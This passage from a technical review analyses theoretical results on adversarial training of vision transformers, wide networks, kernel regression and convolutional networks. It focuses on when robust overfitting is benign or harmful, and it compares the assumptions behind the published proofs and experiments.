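To test the regimes, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 25 two-patch examples, with d = 1,024, d_h = 512 and an SNR of 16. At ε = 0.02s, the robust training loss fell to zero and almost all the attention moved to the signal patch. At ε = 0.1s, the loss also fell to zero, but more slowly, and attention stayed nearly uniform while the value matrix grew the most. At ε = 0.5s, the loss did not fall.

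These runs show the three behaviours in the predicted order, but they do not locate the boundaries between them. With d_h = 512, s/log d_h is 0.16s, so the run at 0.1s would count as a small budget unless the hidden constant is well below 1. Varying d_h would be a better test, since the threshold is inversely proportional to log d_h and should halve when d_h is squared.

The limits above give a better explanation of the failure at 0.5s than Zhang and colleagues do. They cite their theorem for budgets of s or more, which does not apply at 0.5s. With two patches, uniform attention can resist attacks of at most 0.35s, and no model that ignores patch order can resist attacks much larger than 0.5s. Zhang and colleagues tracked the loss, attention and value weights in these runs but not the test error, so the runs do not show that the linear model's overfitting was benign.

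A separate experiment tested the condition on n·SNR², using 16 patches, 2 to 22 training examples, SNRs from 0.16 to 16 and ε = 0.05s. Robust accuracy was high above a boundary that roughly followed n·SNR² = constant. Since uniform attention over 16 patches cannot withstand perturbations of this size, the successful models must have learned non-uniform attention.

Zhang and colleagues call the condition necessary, but their theorem proves only that it is sufficient. One of their results also does not fit a constant near 1. At an SNR of 12, robustness improved only with more training data, although two examples already give n·SNR² = 288. The more likely reason is that such a small sample may lack one class, which happens half the time with two examples.

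For the experiments on real images, they scaled each MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet image to the same length and added Gaussian noise to set the SNR. A transformer with two attention layers became more accurate, with and without attacks, as n and the SNR increased. So did a pre-trained ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, when they trained only the query, key and value matrices of its last attention layer. The same pattern appeared when they trained against several attack norms at once, though robust accuracy was lower.

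This is weak evidence for the theory, because almost any learning method improves with more data and less noise. Some of the perturbation budgets were also small. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 1% of the image's ℓ2 norm, or roughly 0.3 at the usual pixel scale, whereas an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can move an image by an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7.

### Wrong labels and memorised noise

"Benign overfitting" means different things in the two theorems. The two-layer network fits wrong labels, so it must learn something false about those examples. The transformer's training labels are all correct, and although it could memorise noise patches, a model that used only the signal patch would also fit the data perfectly. Frei and colleagues make the same distinction between their own result and a concurrent one on convolutional networks with signal and noise patches. Under the stricter definition, which requires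 a model to interpolate noisy labels, only the two-layer result is benign overfitting.

The conditions on the data reflect this difference. If the noise in the cluster model has variance 1, its SNR² is s²/d, so d ≥ C·n·s² means that n·SNR² is at most 1/C. The transformer theorem instead requires n·SNR² to be at least a constant. The two-layer network can fit a wrong label quickly only if the example's own noise outweighs the signal it shares with the other examples, whereas the transformer must learn the shared signal first.

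How the permitted budget grows with the signal depends on the same quantity, n·SNR². For the two-layer network, the limit s²√(n/d)/C equals s·√(n·SNR²)/C, so the network can resist perturbations of only a small fraction of s when n·SNR² is small. For the transformer, where n·SNR² is larger, the limit is a constant fraction of s, or s/log d_h if attention must keep working. In both cases, doubling the signal and the budget together strengthens the robust guarantee.

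Zhang and colleagues' conditions imply that the signal grows with the dimension relative to the noise, although they say that, unlike Chen and colleagues, they do not need a growing signal. They require d to be at least of order n²d_h and d_h to be at least of order n², so n can be at most about d^(1/4). With n·SNR² at least a constant, s/σ must be at least of order d^(3/8), which lies within the range Chen and colleagues assume.

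### Separable data and shallow models

Both theorems rely on data that a linear rule can separate almost perfectly, apart from wrong labels. For the transformer, when the signal is strong, a rule can classify the data by summing the patches and comparing the result with the two signals. The theorems therefore do not cover tasks in which a network must learn a complicated boundary between classes. The distribution-free stability bounds for two-layer networks avoid such assumptions, but they guarantee low risk only if a good robust network lies near the starting point.

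The required dimensions are also far larger than those of image datasets. For the transformer, with 22 examples, an SNR of 1 and a target loss of 0.01, the conditions require d_h of about 5 million and d of about 2 × 10¹³, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiments used 128 and 1,024, respectively. Applying the theorem to an ℓ∞ attack also means treating a budget of ε as an ℓ2 budget of up to ε√d, which makes the limit on ε much stricter.

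Neither analysis covers training on small batches or networks with several trained layers. Both also assume that the attacker finds the exact worst perturbation at each step. This assumption is stronger for these models than for a linear classifier, where a formula gives the worst perturbation. For a network with attention, PGD only approximates it.

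## Network models in which robust overfitting is proved

Stability bounds allow for robust overfitting but do not prove that it occurs. Researchers have proved bad outcomes directly for very wide networks, kernel regression and a small convolutional network. None of these proofs reproduces the whole curve that Rice and colleagues measured, in which robust test error first falls and then rises.

### Very wide networks

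In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) study fully connected networks of any depth in the lazy regime, where a network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Training with squared loss therefore has an exact solution, which they extend to adversarial training.

To do so, they simplify the attack. A hard limit on the perturbation is awkward in continuous time, so their attacker performs gradient ascent on the loss for a fixed time, at a speed that sets the strength of the attack. In the linear approximation, the attacker also uses the gradient of the untrained network at each clean input.

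Let eᵢ be the residual on example i, which is the network's output minus the label. The loss is eᵢ²/2, so each uphill movement increases the residual in proportion to its current size. The whole attack therefore multiplies eᵢ by a factor aᵢ of at least 1. With very small training steps, the vector e of residuals on the clean examples changes at the rate

de/dt = −G·A·e

where G is the kernel matrix of the training inputs and A is a diagonal matrix of the factors aᵢ. Without an attack, A is the identity matrix I. The solution for any input x is

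f_t(x) = f₀(x) − k(x) · G⁻¹ · (I − exp(−G·C(t))) · e₀

Here f₀ is the untrained network, e₀ holds its residuals, and k(x) holds the similarities between x and the training inputs. C(t) is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of aᵢ over training up to time t. In ordinary training every entry equals t, so the attack in effect gives each example its own training time, which is longer than t.

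As t grows, the exponential vanishes and leaves

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) − k(x) · G⁻¹ · e₀

The factors aᵢ have disappeared, so this is the network that ordinary training would have produced. With a single example, G = 1 and a = 1.5, the residual at time 1 is 22% of its starting value, compared with 37% without an attack. At time 10 both are below 0.01%. Fu and Wang call this convergence to the ordinary network "degeneration" and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting. If they are right, early stopping helps because it preserves the effect of the attack.

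They make an exception for strong attacks, which can make some clocks run vastly faster than others and might change the limit. The exception is unnecessary within their model, because e·G⁻¹e falls at the rate 2Σaᵢeᵢ². Since every aᵢ is at least 1, e·G⁻¹e shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2λt), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of G, so all residuals vanish at any attack strength. This argument also avoids a shortcut used to derive the formula for f_t. That shortcut is exact only if the attack strength stays constant during training or the matrices involved commute.

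### Where the wide-network account falls short

The theorem describes where training ends but does not give the robust risk at any time, so it does not prove that the network was more robust earlier. Hou and colleagues address part of this gap, but only for wide networks trained without attacks on noisy, low-dimensional data. In that setting, stopping early achieves the best possible rate, while interpolating the data ruins robustness.

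If the factors aᵢ are the same for every example, adversarial training passes through the same networks as ordinary training but reaches them sooner. At infinite width, this happens whenever the inputs have equal length and the attacks have equal strength. Any robustness midway through such a run comes from incomplete training, not from the attack.

The predicted end point also doesn't match the errors that real adversarial training makes on its training images under attack. An ordinary network usually fails under attack on its training images as well as on new ones, whereas real adversarial training ends with high robust accuracy on the training images. For example, Cheng and colleagues measured 95% after ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10.

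The mismatch comes from using the slope of the untrained network. An attacker who follows that slope with a fixed budget ε raises |eᵢ| to |eᵢ| + εvᵢ, where vᵢ is the length of the slope. Training cannot change vᵢ, so it can at best reduce eᵢ to zero, as ordinary training does. In linear regression, by contrast, the slope is the weight vector, and adversarial training with a large enough budget shrinks it. Fu and Wang prove that their simplification becomes exact as the layers widen, but only for a fixed training time and with an input dimension that also grows. The infinite-time limit applies to the linear approximation.

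### Training the clocks directly

Fu and Wang turn their formula into Adv-NTK, a training method for infinitely wide networks. Adv-NTK treats the entries of C(t) as adjustable numbers, one for each training image and class. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 10,000 images defined the network, and the method adjusted the numbers to minimise the robust loss on another 2,000 images under PGD. The table gives robust test accuracy in per cent for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The finite networks in the last column used all 12,000 images.

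| Network and depth | Infinite width, ordinary training | Infinite width, Adv-NTK | Finite width, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 | 2.8 | 23.5 | 26.9 |
| Fully connected, 5 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 21.1 |
| Fully connected, 10 | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Convolutional, 3 | 1.3 | 26.8 | 12.6 |
| Convolutional, 5 | 1.7 | 23.5 | 11.1 |
| Convolutional, 10 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 10.0 |

Adv-NTK is 10 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary infinite network. The comparison with finite networks is less informative, because the deepest ones scored exactly 10% in every repetition, the accuracy a network gets by always predicting the same class. Adv-NTK did not beat the best checkpoint of finite adversarial training.

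Fu and Wang take these gains as support for their theory. The gains show that suitable clocks can make a wide network more robust. But Adv-NTK picks the clocks by minimising robust loss on held-out images, and it does not restrict them to values that adversarial training could produce.

### Kernel regression that is flat only at the training points

In *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, Zhang and Li (2023) let the attack follow the slope of the trained function. They fit functions f with squared loss and a penalty λ‖f‖², where the kernel norm ‖f‖ measures the complexity of f, and study the limit of small λ and small ε.

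For a small ℓ2 attack, the residual on example i grows by about ε times the length of the slope ∇f(xᵢ). When λ is small, the function fits the labels almost exactly. Among the functions that do so, training then approximately minimises

(ε²/n) · Σ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² + λ‖f‖²

The result depends on how λ compares with ε². If λ is small but much larger than ε², the penalty dominates and training returns the ordinary kernel interpolator. If λ is much smaller than ε², the attack term dominates and forces the slope to zero at every training point.

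A function that is flat at each training point changes little under small attacks there, but it must be steeper between the points. For example, a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has slope 1 throughout, whereas the cubic 3t² − 2t³, which is flat at both ends, reaches a slope of 1.5 in the middle. Such a function is therefore robust on the training data and less robust elsewhere, much like an overfitted network.

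Zhang and Li prove the consequences in two special cases, one with two nearby training points and one with a quadratic kernel. With too little penalty, the adversarially trained function has a higher standard error and a larger maximum slope than ordinary kernel regression. With a penalty of order ε², both are lower. For general kernels, they prove only that too little penalty makes the maximum slope at least 11% larger. The maximum slope is an imperfect substitute for robust risk because it measures the function at its steepest point rather than at a typical input.

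This end point contradicts the one Fu and Wang derive. In their model, long training leads to the ordinary interpolator because the slopes at the training points cannot change. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot be flat at the training points and steep between them. For a linear model, the expression above selects the minimum-norm interpolator, which agrees with what Ribeiro and colleagues found for small budgets.

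Zhang and Li treat early stopping as regularisation. By the usual rule of thumb, stopping after T steps of size α acts like a penalty of about 1/(αT). Overfitting would then begin once αT is well above 1/ε², which is 16 times sooner at a budget of 8/255 than at 2/255. This threshold depends much more strongly on ε than the stopping time of Xiao and colleagues, which scales as 1/√ε.

The image experiments only partly fit the theory. They used random perturbations instead of attacks, 100 training images and pairs of MNIST digits. For the digits 1 and 6, the squared test error was 0.069 with almost no penalty, 0.061 with the best penalty and 0.089 for ordinary kernel regression. Too little penalty raised the error somewhat, but the perturbed training still beat ordinary regression, which the theory does not predict. Zhang and Li suspect that numerical problems explain the mismatch.

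### A network that memorises noise to resist attacks

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats the vulnerability of lazily trained networks as a reason to study training beyond the lazy regime, although Fu and Wang object that the proof of this vulnerability requires inputs on a unit sphere. To try to explain why adversarially trained networks classify new clean images well but fail on new attacked ones, Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, analyse a network whose filters learn a feature of the data.

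Their data follow much the same patch model as the small vision transformer's, again with correct labels, except that the two classes have opposite signals. The signal patch is s·y·w, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and w is a fixed unit vector. The SNR grows as a power of the patch dimension d.

The network applies the same filters to every patch, raises each output to an odd power q, such as 3, and sums the results. Gradient descent minimises a mixture of ordinary and robust logistic loss. The theorem requires some weight on the ordinary loss, so it excludes plain adversarial training. During training, the attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along w.

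The budget is almost as long as the signal, at ε = s(1 − 1/√d) up to logarithms. With d = 100, the attack can remove 90% of the signal. If q = 3, the attacked signal then contributes only a thousandth as much to the output as the clean signal. This large difference produces three phases of training:

1. The filters turn towards w, faster and faster, until the network can classify clean examples by their signal.
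2. This growth almost stops. The clean examples already have a low loss, and the attacked examples pull the filters towards w with only a thousandth of the original force.
3. The attacked examples still have a high loss, so the filters align with the noise patches of individual training examples. The attacker does not touch these patches, so the memorised noise is enough to classify the attacked training examples correctly.

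For q = 3, memorising the noise takes about n·SNR³ times as many steps as learning the signal. At the end of training, the standard test error and the robust training error both tend to zero as d grows, but the robust test error is at least one half. A new input has new noise patches, so the memorised noise does not help classify it once the attack has removed most of the signal.

A robust solution exists for the attack used in training. If every filter pointed along w and were long enough, the network would classify every attacked example correctly from the small part of the signal that the attack leaves. Training fails to find this solution because it can lower the loss sooner by memorising noise.

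The low robust training error depends on restricting the attacker to the signal patch. The noise patches have small norm compared with the signal, so an attacker who could also change them could reverse them and still have nearly enough budget left to erase the signal. The memorised noise would then count against the correct label.

Fu and Wang raise a different objection, that the first version of this analysis does not explain why a network loses robustness it already had. The theorem does describe only the end of training, so it proves a large robust generalisation gap but not a rise in robust test error.

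In a simulation with 20 training examples, two patches of dimension 100, s = 10 and σ = 1, the network reached 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training set, but 98.5% clean and 17.5% robust accuracy on the test set. The signal and noise components followed the predicted phases. However, the budget was 10, equal to the length of the signal, and the theorem requires a smaller budget. At a budget of 10, as in the cluster model, no classifier can exceed 50% robust test accuracy. A budget of 9 would be a fairer test of whether training fails to find a robust solution that exists.

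### How many parameters robustness needs

Li and Li also ask how large a network must be for this outcome. They assume that the two classes are more than 2ε apart and that a network of moderate size classifies clean data well but is not robust. We can draw a ball of radius ε around each training input, assign the correct label everywhere inside it, and keep the original network's predictions outside the balls. The new classifier resists every attack on the training set. It makes no extra mistakes on clean data, because a new input within ε of a training input must belong to the same class. New inputs far from all the balls remain as vulnerable as before.

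The balls need only about n·d extra parameters, where d is now the dimension of the whole input. Li and Li construct data that meet the same assumptions but on which a ReLU network needs exponentially many parameters in d to avoid a substantial robust test error. They suggest that adversarial training ends up memorising the training points because this takes far fewer parameters. The exponential requirement is a worst case and does not apply to data with a simple robust rule, such as two well-separated clusters.

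In the experiments, fitting attacked images required larger networks. On CIFAR-10, widening a 34-layer residual network by a factor of ten raised robust training accuracy from 64% to 99.6%. On MNIST, the smaller convolutional networks learned to give the same answer for every attacked image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. On both datasets, training loss fell first as the networks grew, and the robust generalisation gap stayed large and narrowed only at larger sizes.

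The product n·d also appears in the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved for a broad class of input distributions. A model needs at least about n·d parameters to push its training error below the label-noise level while its output changes at a bounded rate with the input. For CIFAR-10 that is about 154 million parameters, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. The comparison is rough, because real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent directions and CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels.

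The law concerns how smoothly a model can fit its training data, which does not settle whether its robustness carries over to new data. Bubeck and Sellke left that connection as an open problem, and More and colleagues address it. Their lower bound on the robust gap of an interpolating model also covers models that fit the noise only partly. If the label noise has variance σ² and the average squared training error is σ² − γ, the gap is at least

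σ² − (√(σ² − γ) + Kε)²

where K again limits how fast the output changes with the input. With σ² = 0.25, a training error of 0.16, K = 1 and ε = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0475. At ε = 0 the same formula gives 0.09, and at ε = 0.1 it gives nothing. The guaranteed gap comes from fitting noise and shrinks as the attack grows, so it cannot explain why robust overfitting tends to be worse at larger budgets.

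More and colleagues then ask how fast the output of such a model must change as its input changes. Over all functions whose rate of change is at most K, they find that K must be at least of order n^(1/d), the same order as in earlier work without the robust loss. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound is uninformative for images. If they consider only functions with a small robust loss, the bound does depend on ε.

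### Which assumptions change the outcome

The networks that overfit harmlessly were a two-layer network trained on data with some wrong labels and a small vision transformer. The table compares the assumptions behind these results with those behind the harmful cases.

| Model | Signal against noise | Training budget | Do the weights stay near their start? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, some wrong labels | n·SNR² small | Up to s | No | Robust on new data for budgets up to a small fraction of s |
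| Vision transformer, correct labels | n·SNR² at least a constant | Up to a constant fraction of s | No | Robust on new data |
| Convolutional network of Li and Li | SNR grows with d | Nearly s | No | Robust test error at least one half |
| Wide network of Fu and Wang | No data model | Attack strength instead of a budget | Yes | Same end point as ordinary training |

The transformer and the convolutional network both learn from a strong signal and correct labels, so the main difference between them is the budget. The growth formulas of Li and Li show how it matters. After the first phase, the attacked signal's contribution to the output grows at a rate proportional to (s − ε)², while the contribution of an example's memorised noise grows in proportion to σ²d/n. The ratio of the two rates is

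n · SNR² · (1 − ε/s)²

This is the quantity in the transformer's condition, calculated using only the signal that remains after the attack. In the simulation, where n = 20 and SNR = 1, it would be 5 at ε = 0.5s but only 0.2 at ε = 0.9s. The ratio is only a rough guide because the starting values also matter. It suggests that a smaller budget or more data would let the network learn the signal before it memorises noise, which is consistent with the experiments of Rice and colleagues, where extra images helped.

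The convolutional network fails even with no wrong labels, while the two-layer network succeeds with some, so wrong labels do not explain why one fails and the other succeeds. The lazy regime does not explain it either, because the convolutional network learns the true feature, which places it outside that regime, and still fails.

Long training is not harmful in itself either. The two-layer network stays robust to small attacks however long it is trained, whereas kernel regression deteriorates as its effective penalty falls below ε². In the model of Li and Li, stopping before the third phase would prevent the memorisation but would also leave the attacked training examples misclassified. The theorem gives no reason to expect a robust network at that point, so it does not explain why early stopping works on images.
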